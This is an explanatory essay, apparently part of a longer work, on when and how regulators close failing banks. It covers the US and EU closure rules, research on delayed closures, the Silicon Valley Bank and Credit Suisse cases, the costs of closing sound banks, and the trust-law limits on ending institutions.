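Bank regulators prepare closures in secret so that people don't find out in time to leave. But an overseer that wants to deter managers has to tell them what will lead to closure, and depositors can read the same rules. American law generally requires regulators to put a critically undercapitalized bank into receivership within 90 days, so anyone who learned that a bank was in that category could guess roughly when it would close. An overseer can announce the grounds for closure and still keep the date secret, but secrecy does less to stop people from leaving early as the bank gets closer to meeting those grounds.

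When a regulator acts quickly, depositors, creditors and managers have less time to act on what they know. For example, a bank might have assets worth $80 million and owe $60 million to insured depositors and $40 million to uninsured ones. If the regulator closes it at once and both groups share the $20 million loss in proportion, the insurance fund loses $12 million. If uninsured depositors withdraw $30 million before the closure, the fund loses about $17 million, even if the assets lose no value in the meantime. König, Mayer and Pothier (2022), in *Optimal Timing of Policy Interventions in Troubled Banks*, weigh this cost of waiting against the chance that waiting will reveal whether the bank is solvent. Lending to the bank gives the regulator more time but increases its losses if the bank turns out to be insolvent, so the regulator may do best to delay the loan as well.

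A stay keeps people from leaving after the overseer acts. It works best when they lose little by staying, as when a sound buyer takes over a derivatives contract on the same terms. If a stay leads to a hurried sale of assets, people have a reason to leave before it starts.

Guarantees are the strongest defence against runs because they remove the reason to withdraw first. But they don't stop managers from moving first, and can make it easier. The savings associations that Akerlof and Romer studied could keep attracting money because the government insured their depositors, who had no need to ask what the managers were doing with it. An overseer that protects counterparties therefore has to watch managers more closely.

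When a supervisor responds in stages, such as by limiting a bank's dividends before requiring it to raise capital, each step is too small to give depositors and creditors a reason to run. Martino and Perotti argue in *Containing Runs on Solvent Banks* that supervisors lacked credible measures of this kind in the spring of 2023, and that the result was forbearance followed by chaotic public bailouts. But the early steps depend on the supervisor's willingness to take the final one, which is to take over the bank. *Capital forbearance in the bank recovery and resolution game* (2022) describes supervisors who ask weak banks to raise capital but are reluctant, for political and financial reasons, to take over those that do not. A bank that expects this reluctance can move first by ignoring the request.

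## Why banks are usually closed too late

The OCC closed United Fidelity well within the 90 days that American law generally allows once a bank is critically undercapitalized, but the FDIC still expects a loss equal to about 31% of the bank's assets. Losses on that scale are common: *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) puts the average since 1993 at 23%. The 90 days start while a bank should still have a little capital left, so the insurance fund should lose very little. But much of the delay comes earlier, before the losses appear in the bank's accounts.

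### The American trigger

Until 1991 American regulators could largely choose when to act, and they preferred to work informally with banks. *Bank Supervision* (1991), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, examined 72 cases of banks that had difficulty meeting minimum capital standards. In about half of them, supervision had neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the cause of the problem. That December, Congress created prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls below set levels.

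Banks must meet several measures of capital. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives these levels for the simplest, which is capital as a share of total assets:

| Category | Capital | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% to 5% | No dividend that would take the bank below 4% |
| Undercapitalized | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, and its growth is limited |
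| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3% | The regulator must take a stronger step, such as ordering a sale of shares or dismissing managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | 2% or less, leaving out intangible assets | The regulator must generally appoint a receiver within 90 days |

The statute, reproduced in GovInfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, lets regulators extend that deadline. With the FDIC's agreement, a regulator may take a different action if it explains in writing why that action would better limit the fund's long-term loss. It must renew that decision every 90 days. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average during the quarter that begins 270 days after it reached that level, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The only exception is for a bank that has positive net worth, is following its recovery plan, has sound or improving earnings and is reducing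 its share of bad loans. The heads of both agencies must also certify that they do not expect the bank to fail.

Regulators can act earlier if they judge a bank's practices unsafe, by treating the bank as if it were one category lower. They can also close a bank on other grounds, but the 90-day period starts only when a bank falls to the 2% threshold.

Regulators nearly always choose the date on which a bank closes. Correia and colleagues count 557 commercial banks that failed between 2000 and 2023, and all but 28 closed on a Friday, the FDIC's preferred day. Before deposit insurance, failures were spread evenly across the week, because depositors or owners usually decided the timing.

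### The European test

European Union law has no equivalent of the 2% line. A 2014 directive sets three conditions for putting a bank into resolution:

- The bank is failing or likely to fail.
- There is no reasonable prospect that a private remedy, such as new investors, or action by the supervisor would prevent the failure in time.
- Resolution is necessary in the public interest.

A bank meets the first condition if it has seriously breached the terms of its licence, if its debts exceed its assets, if it cannot pay what it owes, or if any of these will happen in the near future. Needing exceptional public support also meets the condition, with some exceptions. For the largest banks in the euro area, the European Central Bank usually decides whether a bank meets this condition, and a separate authority, the Single Resolution Board, rules on the public interest.

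Officials can act when a bank is "likely to fail", even if its accounts don't yet show a problem. In June 2017 the European Central Bank declared Spain's Banco Popular failing or likely to fail because it was running out of cash, although it had recently reported enough capital to meet its requirements. Another bank, Santander, bought it overnight for one euro.

Later that month the Single Resolution Board found that two failing banks in north-eastern Italy did not meet the public-interest condition for resolution, so Italy wound them up under its own law and spent about €4.8 billion of public money to help another bank take over their business. In June 2025 negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed on changes meant to bring more small and medium-sized banks into resolution.

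Suppose a bank reports capital of 4.5%, but its supervisor privately estimates that it is really 1%. Under the American rule, the 90 days do not start until the accounts change. Under the European test, officials could act at once, but they would have to defend their estimate against the bank's owners. A rule tied to the published figure spares officials that argument and also prevents one kind of panic. Walther and White (2020), in *Rules versus Discretion in Bank Resolution*, point out that when a regulator acts on its own judgement, creditors may conclude that it knows something worse than they do. They learn nothing new if a published figure forces the regulator to act.

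### Whether the American trigger worked

The financial crisis was the first serious test of prompt corrective action. GAO followed the 569 banks that became undercapitalized or worse between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed, each at a cost to the insurance fund. Another 223 were still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks, 46 had merged or dissolved at little or no cost to the fund, and only 30 were open and out of trouble.

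The median loss was 27.7% of assets among the 270 banks and 29.1% among 25 banks that failed without first becoming undercapitalized. After adjusting for differences in the banks' condition, GAO estimated that going through the process reduced losses by one to three percentage points, an effect too small to distinguish from chance.

The process had little time to work, because nearly half of the banks failed within two quarters of becoming undercapitalized. Yet more than 80% of failed banks had spent over a year on a regulator's watch list, on average. In many cases the regulator took no enforcement action, or acted only days before the bank failed or its capital fell below the minimum. GAO found that bad loans and shortages of ready cash were important predictors of failure, and recommended that regulators consider an additional trigger that would respond sooner than capital.

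Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, estimated how much an earlier trigger for closing banks could have saved. They replaced the official capital ratio with measures that count some of the likely loss on bad loans. For example, a bank with $5 million in capital and $100 million in assets, including $8 million of loans that borrowers have stopped repaying, has an official ratio of 5%. If half of that $8 million will be lost, the true ratio is about 1%.

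Cole and White applied this approach to 433 banks that regulators closed between 2007 and 2014. According to Florida Atlantic University, where Cole teaches, the banks had fallen below 2% on the new measures an average of 12 to 18 months before they closed. Closing them at that point could have saved as much as $18.5 billion, or 37% of the $49.8 billion that the closures cost.

The $18.5 billion is an upper estimate, and it covers only banks that eventually closed. A regulator using the new measures would also have closed some banks that fell below 2% and later recovered, and the estimate leaves out the cost of those closures.

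### Why regulators hesitate

Regulators delay partly because they dislike closing banks. In *The Costs of Closing Failed Banks*, Kang, Lowery and Wardlaw (2015) modelled a regulator who can close a troubled bank now or wait, knowing that waiting may raise the eventual cost. They then used real decisions to infer how much regulators wanted to avoid closures. For example, if waiting would raise the expected loss from $10 million to $14 million and regulators still tended to wait, they must have acted as though closing the bank carried an extra cost of at least $4 million.

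Kang and colleagues found that, in closures between 1986 and 1992, regulators wanted to put off costs, avoided closing the largest and smallest troubled banks, and responded to political influence. In the University of Texas at Dallas's *Study delves into regulators' decision-making in bank closures* (2015), Wardlaw said that these problems had gone by 2008–2012 and credited reforms that regulators made after the earlier crisis. A good reason for waiting that the researchers could not observe, such as ongoing negotiations with a buyer, would look like reluctance in their results.

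Elections offer cleaner evidence, since their dates usually have nothing to do with the health of a particular bank. In *Elections, political competition and bank failure*, Liu and Ngo (2014) found that US banks were about 45% less likely to fail in the year before an election for state governor. The effect was stronger where the governor's party controlled both houses of the legislature.

*The Politics of Bank Failures* (Brown and Dinç, 2005) found the same pattern among large private banks in 21 emerging markets in the 1990s. About a quarter of these banks failed within seven years, but governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or withdraw its licence before an election than after one. Their later paper, *Too Many to Fail?* (2011), found that these governments were also less likely to act against a failing bank when the rest of the banking system was weak. Acharya and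 Yorulmazer's theory predicts this, but weak government budgets may be part of the reason, since the effect was stronger where deficits were large.

Voters can cause delay even if they want banks closed promptly. Agur (2021), in *Politically Robust Financial Regulation*, models a public that cannot see whether a bank is solvent and punishes the government when it learns of a failure, because taxpayers bear the cost. The government then has a reason to hide the insolvency and hope the bank recovers. In this model, it hides the insolvency by letting the bank value its assets at their original cost. The loss then never appears in the bank's accounts, so no official has to decide to spare the bank.

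### What stricter examiners change

If Wardlaw is right that regulators had largely overcome their reluctance by 2008, the large losses in that year's crisis need another explanation. Correia and colleagues offer one in their study of more than 200,000 bank examinations from 2000 to 2023.

Examiners give each bank a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) reports that these ratings can identify close to 90% of the banks that will fail within a year while wrongly flagging about 5% of the others, the same accuracy as the invented test in the earlier bank example. But only 0.29% of banks failed within a year, according to a presentation of the study, so a flagged bank would have about a 5% chance of failing. With a stricter cutoff, the ratings catch about 75% of failing banks and wrongly flag fewer than 1% of the rest, which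 raises the chance to about 18%.

Part of this accuracy is circular, because the supervisors who rate a bank also help decide whether it closes. Even among banks with the worst rating, a 5, only about 30% failed within three years. Closing all of them would have meant closing more than two banks that would not have failed in that time for each one that would have.

Examiners' ratings predict bank failures much less accurately several years ahead than within a year. Given one bank that will fail and one that will not, the ratings rank the failing bank as riskier 96% of the time if the failure is within a year, but only 66% of the time if it is four to five years away. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For failures four to five years away, measures from banks' published accounts, including how fast their loans are growing, are right 78% of the time. By the time examiners are confident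 that a bank will fail, it has usually already made the loans that will cause the failure.

Examiners also help produce the capital figure that triggers closure. In the five years before failure, a typical bank's capital falls, as a share of its assets, by about nine percentage points, and about four of those points appear only when the bank revises accounts it has already filed. Such revisions become much more common after an examination. The American rule therefore still depends on judgement. Correia and colleagues write in a later version of their paper that closures follow hard information about capital, but that supervision partly produces that information.

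Many banks reach the lowest capital levels so late that regulators have little time to issue a formal order under prompt corrective action. This may be why only about a quarter of failing banks received one, although GAO found that most became undercapitalized before they failed.

Correia and colleagues measured the effect of stricter examination by studying some smaller banks where federal and state examiners take turns. Federal examiners tend to be tougher. Some of these banks were due a federal examination early in the 2008 crisis only because the state had led their previous one, so comparing them with the others resembles an experiment.

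Banks with stricter examiners recorded more losses and paid lower dividends. They were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, a large effect compared with the sample's average failure rate of 3.4%. When they failed, they closed about 432 days sooner and cost the fund less, by about 9 percentage points of their assets. The estimated saving is imprecise because it is based on only 116 failed banks.

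The fund can lose more in total even when it loses less per failure. Suppose that lenient examiners close 20 of 1,000 equal-sized banks, and the fund loses 30% of assets at each. Stricter examiners close the same 20 at the same loss, plus 30 healthier banks at a loss of 10% each. The average loss falls from 30% to 18%, but the total loss rises by half. Correia and colleagues list the closure of healthier banks as one likely reason for the lower cost per failure, along with faster closure, lower dividends and more accurate accounts.

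The rise in failures also means that some banks survived the crisis under lenient examiners when stricter ones would have closed them. These banks may have been sound enough to keep open or just lucky.

### Silicon Valley Bank

In 2023 a trigger based on capital failed. At the end of 2022 Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, had $209 billion in assets. Its reported capital of about $16 billion made it comfortably "well capitalized". It held $91 billion of bonds that it said it would keep to maturity. Rising interest rates had cut their market value by about $15 billion, but its reported capital did not include that loss. Counting the loss and ignoring tax, its capital would have been about half a percent of its assets, far below the 2% line.

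On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss and needed to raise capital. The next day depositors withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, and they were expected to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of 10 March, without waiting for the end of the business day. The FDIC's inspector general later found that Signature and First Republic, two other banks that failed that spring, had also counted as well capitalized in the examinations before they failed.

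Correia and colleagues note that Silicon Valley Bank was rated 2, meaning satisfactory, which is rare for a bank about to fail. Its examiners had seen some of the trouble. A Federal Reserve review in April 2023 found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had been preparing an informal agreement to make the bank fix some of its weaknesses, but had not finished it when the bank failed.

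Counting bond losses would have exposed the problem, but it would also have raised many false alarms. American banks had about $620 billion of unrecorded losses on their securities at the end of 2022, and nearly all of the banks survived. When interest rates rise, a bank whose depositors accept low interest earns more on their money, which offsets some of its bond losses. That works only if the depositors stay, and about 94% of deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were uninsured. A trigger that combined bond losses with uninsured deposits would have singled out Silicon Valley Bank much better than either figure alone.

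In October 2025 two American regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, proposed to intervene on fewer grounds, focusing formal warnings and enforcement on practices likely to cause material financial harm. Examiners with fewer minor complaints to pursue might deal with the serious ones sooner. But weak management often appears before financial harm does, and the proposal would make it harder to act on weak management alone.

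### Credit Suisse

On 19 March 2023, nine days after Silicon Valley Bank closed, the Swiss government announced that UBS would take over its rival Credit Suisse for CHF 3 billion. The Swiss authorities had spent years preparing a resolution plan for Credit Suisse, one of the world's 30 or so most important banks, but decided not to use it. The bank had lost CHF 138 billion of deposits in the last quarter of 2022 after a series of scandals and losses. Its reported capital still looked strong, and on 15 March the Swiss central bank and FINMA, the financial regulator, announced that Credit Suisse met their capital and liquidity requirements.

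Under the resolution plan, FINMA would have wiped out the shareholders and turned tens of billions of francs of the bank's bonds into new shares. Credit Suisse would have continued as a separate bank with far more capital. FINMA had the documents ready that weekend. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, concluded in October 2023 that resolution had been a workable alternative. It also identified obstacles, including the lack of an established public source of emergency cash and the difficulty of applying American securities law to the exchange of bonds for shares.

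The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that resolution was legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage. No authority had ever resolved a bank of this kind, and markets were already nervous. The plan would have restored the bank's capital, but the immediate problem was that customers no longer trusted the bank. A takeover by UBS gave them a stronger bank to trust. That argument is reasonable, but it means the plan was designed for a different kind of failure.

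UBS's takeover of Credit Suisse needed a government guarantee of up to CHF 9 billion against losses and much larger government backing for emergency loans. UBS gave up these guarantees in August 2023 without using the CHF 9 billion. FINMA also wrote off about CHF 16 billion of Credit Suisse bonds, which a Swiss court later held to be unlawful. The longer-term drawback is that Switzerland now has only one bank of global importance, so a future government could not rescue UBS by selling it to a Swiss rival of similar size.

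The Swiss parliament's inquiry into Credit Suisse, which reported in December 2024, blamed the bank's managers most, but also criticized the regulator, FINMA. In 2017 FINMA had relaxed the way the parent bank calculated its capital, and the inquiry found that without this relief the bank could not have met its capital requirements in 2022. FINMA carried out more than 100 on-site inspections between 2018 and 2022, according to its own review, but it could not impose fines, and its warnings had too little effect. In June 2025 the Swiss government proposed giving FINMA stronger powers to intervene early and requiring UBS to hold more capital against its foreign subsidiaries.

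According to ABA Banking Journal (2026), the FDIC and the Federal Reserve found no shortcomings in the 2025 plans for closing the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, called the process "seriously flawed" and doubted that it added much. The Credit Suisse case supports part of his complaint, since the authorities didn't follow the bank's plan. But the FSB's review suggests that the preparation gave the Swiss authorities a second option in case the talks with UBS failed.

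### When waiting is the better choice

Closing a bank can harm people who never dealt with it. *Fighting Failure* (Ivanov and Karolyi, 2021) uses the legal threshold for closing American banks to estimate the local effects. Closures reduced growth in employment and in the number of workplaces by up to six percentage points, mostly in small and less urban counties. The large banks that took over appear to have lent less to local small businesses. Correia and colleagues found that loans grew by about six percentage points less between 2008 and 2013 at banks with stricter examiners. Some of the lost lending would probably only have kept failing borrowers afloat, but loans to ordinary businesses fell as well.

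A closure can also cast doubt on other banks. In *Reputational contagion and optimal regulatory forbearance* (2013), Morrison and White consider depositors who don't know how well the regulator keeps bad banks out of the system. Suppose they think the regulator is 80% likely to be competent, and that each bank has a 1% chance of failing under a competent regulator and a 10% chance under an incompetent one. They would then put each bank's chance of failing at 2.8%. If the regulator closes one bank, their confidence in its competence drops to 29%, and their estimate for every other bank rises to 7.4%. Depositors at those banks now have more reason to withdraw their money, even though the banks themselves haven't changed.

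Morrison and White conclude that a regulator may do best to stop a panic by quietly sparing a failing bank. This works only if depositors don't find out. A regulator that is open about its decisions earns more trust from depositors in normal times, but it can't stop a panic this way.

The other reasons for waiting do not require secrecy. A regulator may leave a bank open to protect local borrowers, or because so many banks are failing that it cannot find buyers for them all. It can still make the bank record its losses, stop paying dividends and stop growing. If the regulator does none of these things, the case for waiting is much weaker, because the owners can use the time to gamble or loot.

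## What it costs to close a bank that might have survived

To measure the cost of closing a bank by mistake, a researcher has to know what would have happened if the bank had stayed open. Comparing places where banks closed with places where they didn't won't reveal this. If a county's income falls by 2% after its bank closes, the closure may have cut off credit to local firms, or a factory may have shut and caused both the bank's losses and the fall in income. The results of whoever buys the bank's loans are a poor guide too. A buyer may profit because the loans were good all along or because the price was too low.

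The best evidence comes from Texas, where the FDIC twice brought down healthy banks because other banks in the same group had failed. In *Are Banks Really Special?*, Ashcraft (2005) found that these failures did lasting harm to local incomes (details are in an earlier version of the study, Ashcraft 2003).

### Healthy banks in failing groups

In 1988 the FDIC lent $1 billion to the two largest banks of First RepublicBank Corporation, the biggest banking group in Texas. The group's 38 other banks guaranteed the loan. When the FDIC declined to renew it in July, the two large banks could not repay, and the FDIC charged the debt to the other 38. Those banks had also lent the two large ones nearly $5 billion, and the combined losses made them all insolvent.

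In October 1992 the FDIC caused the failure of 18 banks owned by another group, First City Bancorporation. A 1989 law lets the FDIC charge a bank for the losses the agency expects from the failure of another bank with the same owner. The FDIC expected to lose $500 million on First City, whose two largest banks had failed, and the other 18 had only $276 million of capital between them.

These failures come close to an experiment because the fatal losses arose mainly in Dallas and Houston, while most of the sister banks' branches were elsewhere in Texas. The sister banks therefore did not fail because of slumps in their own counties. Most Texas banks that failed between 1980 and 2000 used up their capital steadily over the two years before failure, but the sister banks' capital hardly changed.

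Ashcraft compared the counties where the sister banks had branches with other Texas counties, controlling for earlier income, other failures and the condition of local banks. The sister banks' deposits averaged about 20% of a county's income. In a county with that average share, First RepublicBank's failures reduced real income by about 2.5% after three years and 3.8% after six. First City's reduced it by 3.5% after three years and 3% after six.

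A sharp fall in lending probably explains much of this. The FDIC put the failed banks into bridge banks, temporary banks that it runs until it finds a buyer. Loans and promised credit at First City's healthy banks fell by 44% in the first quarter after the closure. A shopkeeper who had borrowed from the same banker for ten years would have had to persuade a stranger to lend.

The First RepublicBank evidence is weaker, because its sister banks were not entirely healthy. They lost $368 million in the first half of 1988, and their problem loans were 6.7% of assets, about twice the share at other banks in the same counties. They had also cut back local lending to support the two large banks, which may have caused some of the lost income. First City's sister banks were in better shape. They had earned about $35 million over the previous 45 months, and Ashcraft left out the counties of the two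 that fell short of capital requirements.

Neither group chose its counties at random. Those counties were more urban than the rest of Texas, and Ashcraft's adjustments may not remove every difference. The comparison also counts income as lost if a business moved to the next county, even though that income stayed in Texas.

Ashcraft accepts that an ordinary bank failure is different, but expects it to do more damage, because other banks may refuse to lend to a badly run bank's customers on the same terms and the local economy is usually weak already. In a simple comparison of more than 3,000 American failures, income after three years was only 0.4% lower on average for a bank of the same relative size, but 3.6% lower when the estimate used only failures in which the bank's deposits were less than 30% of county income. The Texas cases are the better guide for an overseer worried about closing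 a sound bank, though the FDIC now usually has a buyer ready when a bank closes, which should reduce the harm.

Sound banks probably don't close often, since Correia, Luck and Verner found that banks usually have mounting losses before they fail. But a bank whose condition has worsened might still have recovered, so we can't tell from their finding how many closures were mistakes.

### First City's surplus

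First City's owners argued that even the two largest banks should have stayed open. *Failing Banks* (GAO, 1995) reviewed the case. The FDIC had already rescued the group in 1988 with $970 million. The new managers expanded into risky loans and paid out $122 million in dividends from $183 million of reported profits. From September 1990 to October 1992, the group lost about $625 million.

In August 1992 First City proposed to save itself by raising more than $300 million. The OCC judged that this would leave it about $200 million short of the capital it needed, and sent examiners to its largest bank, in Houston. They concluded that the bank had set aside $67 million too little for bad loans. The bank had about $28 million of capital, so setting aside that much more made it insolvent. On 30 October the OCC closed the Houston bank, Texas's banking commissioner closed the Dallas bank, and the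 FDIC's demands for payment caused the other 18 to fail.

GAO could not tell from the examiners' papers how they had arrived at $67 million and had to ask them, but it did not question the decision to close the bank. If the shortfall had been less than $28 million, the Houston bank would still have been solvent that day. The bank might not have lasted much longer, since the OCC expected further losses to use up nearly all its capital by year's end.

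The FDIC's loss forecast was even less certain. Its officials' estimates ranged from $300 million to more than $1 billion, and the board settled on about $500 million. Three months later, 30 buyers bid for the banks. The FDIC had expected a premium of 1% but received 17%, and it now forecast a surplus of $60 million. By June 1994 it thought the surplus might exceed $200 million.

The surplus does not prove that the two largest banks were sound, because it covers all 20 banks and the value of the healthy ones may have offset losses at the others. Closure also let the buyers escape expensive contracts, and the FDIC agreed to share losses on $2.5 billion of assets. Ashcraft adds that Texas property prices recovered and selling the banks separately attracted small banks that wanted to expand.

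The forecast still mattered a lot to the 18 sister banks. If the FDIC had expected to lose less than $276 million, they could together have covered the loss and stayed solvent, though with little capital left, but even the officials' lowest estimate was higher than that.

First City's creditors got back all they had lent. The owners sued, and in June 1994 the FDIC signed a settlement worth more than $200 million, according to GAO. Ashcraft puts it at about $350 million. The money came from the proceeds of the failed banks, so the insurance fund paid nothing. The owners recovered part of their banks' value, but by then 12 other institutions owned the banks.

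### Selling to the wrong buyer

A closure can also destroy value if the bank goes to a buyer that is less able to run it. *Selling Failed Banks* (Granja, Matvos and Seru, 2017) found that most failed banks go to buyers from the same county with similar kinds of business, as long as those buyers have enough capital. When local banks are short of capital, the buyer tends to be farther away and less similar.

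Suppose a failed bank is worth $100 million to a local rival that can afford to bid only $70 million. It is worth $80 million to a distant bank, which wins with a bid of $71 million. The insurance fund receives $29 million less than the bank was worth to the local rival. But only $20 million of value is lost, because the distant bank gains the other $9 million by buying cheaply. V, the value that a mistaken closure destroys, should include the $20 million but not the $9 million.

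Granja and colleagues report that the FDIC loses an average of 28% of a failed bank's assets when it sells the bank, and that poorly capitalized bidders explain part of this. Most of the rest presumably reflects bad loans rather than the closure. A sound bank is valuable partly because its bankers know their borrowers, and Chicago Booth, a business school, quotes Seru as saying that such relationships are "not so easily replaced". A mistaken closure is therefore likely to cost most during a banking crisis, when local buyers are short of capital. First City was lucky to be sold after the worst of the Texas crisis had passed.

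### What a court can restore

A court usually cannot bring a closed bank back, and even a successful challenge may achieve little at first, as the dispute over Credit Suisse's bonds shows. When UBS took over the bank in March 2023, the Swiss regulator FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off AT1 bonds with a face value of about CHF 16.5 billion. A bank may write off such bonds in certain emergencies. About 3,000 investors appealed.

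On 1 October 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court revoked FINMA's order to write off the bonds (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). It found that the emergency described in the bond contracts had not occurred, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the public support it received was meant to provide cash. It also found that no law gave FINMA the power to order the write-off, and that the emergency rule the government had adopted on the day of the order was unconstitutional.

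The investors have not been paid. The court left open whether to reverse the write-off, and FINMA (2025) announced that it would appeal. UBS said the same in a statement quoted by Family Wealth Report, and stressed that the court had not ordered any remedy. The court then suspended the other investors' cases until the Supreme Court rules (Federal Administrative Court, *Suspension of AT1 cases*, 2025). The head of a Swiss pension fund that lost CHF 100 million told IPE, a pensions magazine, that the case would take years. The appeal was still pending on 22 October 2026 (Bilanz, *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni*, 2026).

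Other rulings on the rescue have favoured the government. In July 2026 a US appeals court in New York rejected a suit by Credit Suisse bondholders (Frank, 2026, *CS-Übernahme*). *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (Feller and Frey, 2026) describes a decision that upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue. In October the Supreme Court ruled that the finance ministry had acted lawfully when it cancelled senior managers' bonuses (*Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut*, 2026). It found that the lower court had read the law too narrowly in holding that the government could only suspend the bonuses temporarily. This ruling may help FINMA in the bond case, but that case also depends on what the contracts allowed.

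If the bondholders win, the hardest question will be how much they lost. Repaying the full CHF 16.5 billion would cost more than five times what UBS paid for the whole bank. If FINMA had carried out its resolution plan, the bondholders would also have suffered heavy losses. No court can observe what the bonds would have been worth without the write-off, because there might then have been no rescue.

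Even starting a case can be difficult once a bank has closed, because the liquidator who takes over has little reason to challenge the closure. When the European Central Bank withdrew the licence of Latvia's Trasta Komercbanka in 2016, the liquidator dismissed the lawyer the old management had hired to contest the decision. In 2019 the European Union's highest court ruled that the dismissal could not end the bank's case. If it could, closing a bank might prevent the bank from ever challenging the closure.

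### No creditor worse off

European Union law protects creditors and shareholders with a rule called "no creditor worse off". If resolution leaves any of them with less than they would have received had the bank gone through ordinary insolvency at the same moment, they are entitled to the difference. An independent valuer estimates what they would have received. In symbols, compensation is

max(I − R, 0),

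where I is what a person would have received in insolvency and R is what the person received in resolution. A bondholder who would have recovered €30 in insolvency but received €20 in resolution gets €10.

The rule gives no compensation for a bank's chance of survival. Suppose a shareholder's stake would have been worth €50 if the bank had recovered, but nothing in insolvency. If the authority closes the bank by mistake, the shareholder gets nothing, because the insolvency value, I, is zero. A bank may be worth saving as a going concern even if a hurried liquidation would leave too little for its shareholders.

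After the Single Resolution Board resolved Spain's Banco Popular in 2017, the valuer, Deloitte, found that the shareholders and the investors whose bonds the board had written off or converted would have received nothing in insolvency. The board refused them compensation in 2020, and the EU's General Court upheld that decision in 2023. The board's valuation before the sale had ranged from minus €8.2 billion to plus €1.3 billion, with a best estimate of minus €2 billion. Some shareholders therefore had reason to think that their bank was worth something, but compensation depended on what they would have received in insolvency, not on whether they were right.

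Compensation for mistaken closures affects an overseer's willingness to act only if the overseer bears the cost. Having to pay makes it require stronger evidence before closing a bank, as blame for mistaken closures does. This can worsen the delays that already make bank failures expensive, unless the overseer is also held responsible for waiting too long.

First City's settlement came from the failed banks' own proceeds, and EU compensation comes from a fund that banks pay into. Both protect investors without making the overseer much more cautious, but a large award against FINMA or the Swiss state would. Judges can check whether an overseer had legal grounds more easily than whether the bank would have survived. An overseer that fears such awards may therefore wait until its grounds are beyond dispute, when the bank's capital may already be gone.

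### Adding local damage to the threshold

The Texas results suggest that V, in the threshold V/(V + L), should include harm to the local economy. Suppose, using illustrative numbers throughout, that a bank has $220 million of assets and $200 million of deposits in a county with $1 billion of income. Closing the bank by mistake would destroy $10 million through lost business and a poorly matched buyer. If the bank is failing, leaving it open would add $20 million to the insurance fund's loss. This is about 9% of the bank's assets, similar to the saving that Correia, Luck and Verner estimated for stricter examiners.

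If a mistaken closure also reduces county income by 3%, or $30 million a year, the threshold depends mainly on how long the loss lasts:

| Local income lost | V | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | 33% |
| For one year | $40 million | 67% |
| For three years | $100 million | 83% |
| Permanently, with future losses discounted at 5% a year | $610 million | 97% |

The local loss raises V but not L, because a bank that is bound to fail will eventually close anyway, and its county will suffer then. If half the lost income had moved to other counties, the three-year threshold would fall from 83% to 73%.

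Only about 30% of banks with the examiners' worst rating fail within three years. With these inputs, that rating alone would not justify closing a bank even if closing it did no local damage.

The $20 million leaves out other harm a failing bank may do, such as setting off runs on sound banks. With V at $100 million, the threshold would fall to 10% only if leaving the bank open did $900 million of harm, four and a half times its deposits, which is hard to believe of a small county bank. If a bank's failure could set off a wider panic, the harm could easily be several times its deposits, but closing such a bank by mistake would also do more damage.

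A buyer ready to lend on the first Monday might have prevented much of the collapse in credit at First City's healthy banks. If such a buyer cut the total local loss in the example to $10 million, V would be $20 million and the threshold would be 50%.

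## What trust law asks before a trustee or court brings an institution down

Officials who close a sound bank by mistake rarely have to cover the loss themselves. A trustee, by contrast, must use the trust's assets for other people (the beneficiaries) or for a stated purpose, on the terms that the trust's creator (the settlor) set, and may personally have to repay any loss from breaking those terms. Courts have therefore had to work out when a trustee may safely bring something to an end.

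### Ending a trust early

Under English law, beneficiaries can end a trust against the settlor's wishes. In *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), a will directed trustees to save up the income from some shares until the beneficiary was 25. He asked for the shares at 21, when he became an adult, and the court let him have them because the will had only postponed the date he would receive them. The same rule lets several beneficiaries end a trust if they are all adults of sound mind, are together entitled to all the trust property, and agree unanimously.

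American courts give the settlor more say. Their rule comes from a Massachusetts case, described in the encyclopedia article *Claflin doctrine*, in which a father left his son $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the rest at 30. The son asked for all of it early. The court refused, partly because the delay might protect him from his own extravagance, according to LexPlug's *Claflin v. Claflin*. Under the rule, beneficiaries cannot end a trust, even unanimously, if that would defeat one of the settlor's "material purposes".

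An overseer that guards a mission is closer to the American trustee. Even if everyone who would gain from ending the organization agrees to end it, they may have no right to do so. It is difficult to decide which purposes are material. Most American states have adopted some version of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that relies on the term but never defines it, as New Hampshire Bar News' *Probate Litigation* (2011) points out.

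The code also lets a court end a trust when, because of circumstances the settlor did not anticipate, ending it would further its purposes. Suppose a trust holds a house for a disabled man to live in, and he moves permanently to a nursing home. Selling the house and spending the money on his care may serve him better than keeping it.

A trustee can end a trust without going to court if the trust is worth less than $50,000 (the figure the model law suggests) and is too small to justify the cost of running it. A trust of $40,000 that costs $2,000 a year to run loses 5% of its value annually, and ending it by mistake would do little harm. The trustee must notify the main beneficiaries first and distribute the money in a way that fits the trust's purposes.

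The settlor can also agree to give up a material purpose. Under the Maine Legislature's *§411. Modification or termination of noncharitable irrevocable trust by consent*, a court must approve ending a trust if the settlor and all the beneficiaries want to end it and the court finds that doing so is in the beneficiaries' best interests.

### Asking a court first

English trustees who have the power to take a drastic step can ask a court to approve it beforehand. Macfarlanes' *Cator v Thynn* explains that lawyers call this approval a "blessing" and that trustees seek it for momentous decisions because it protects them from later claims. The procedure is named after the case *Public Trustee v Cooper*.

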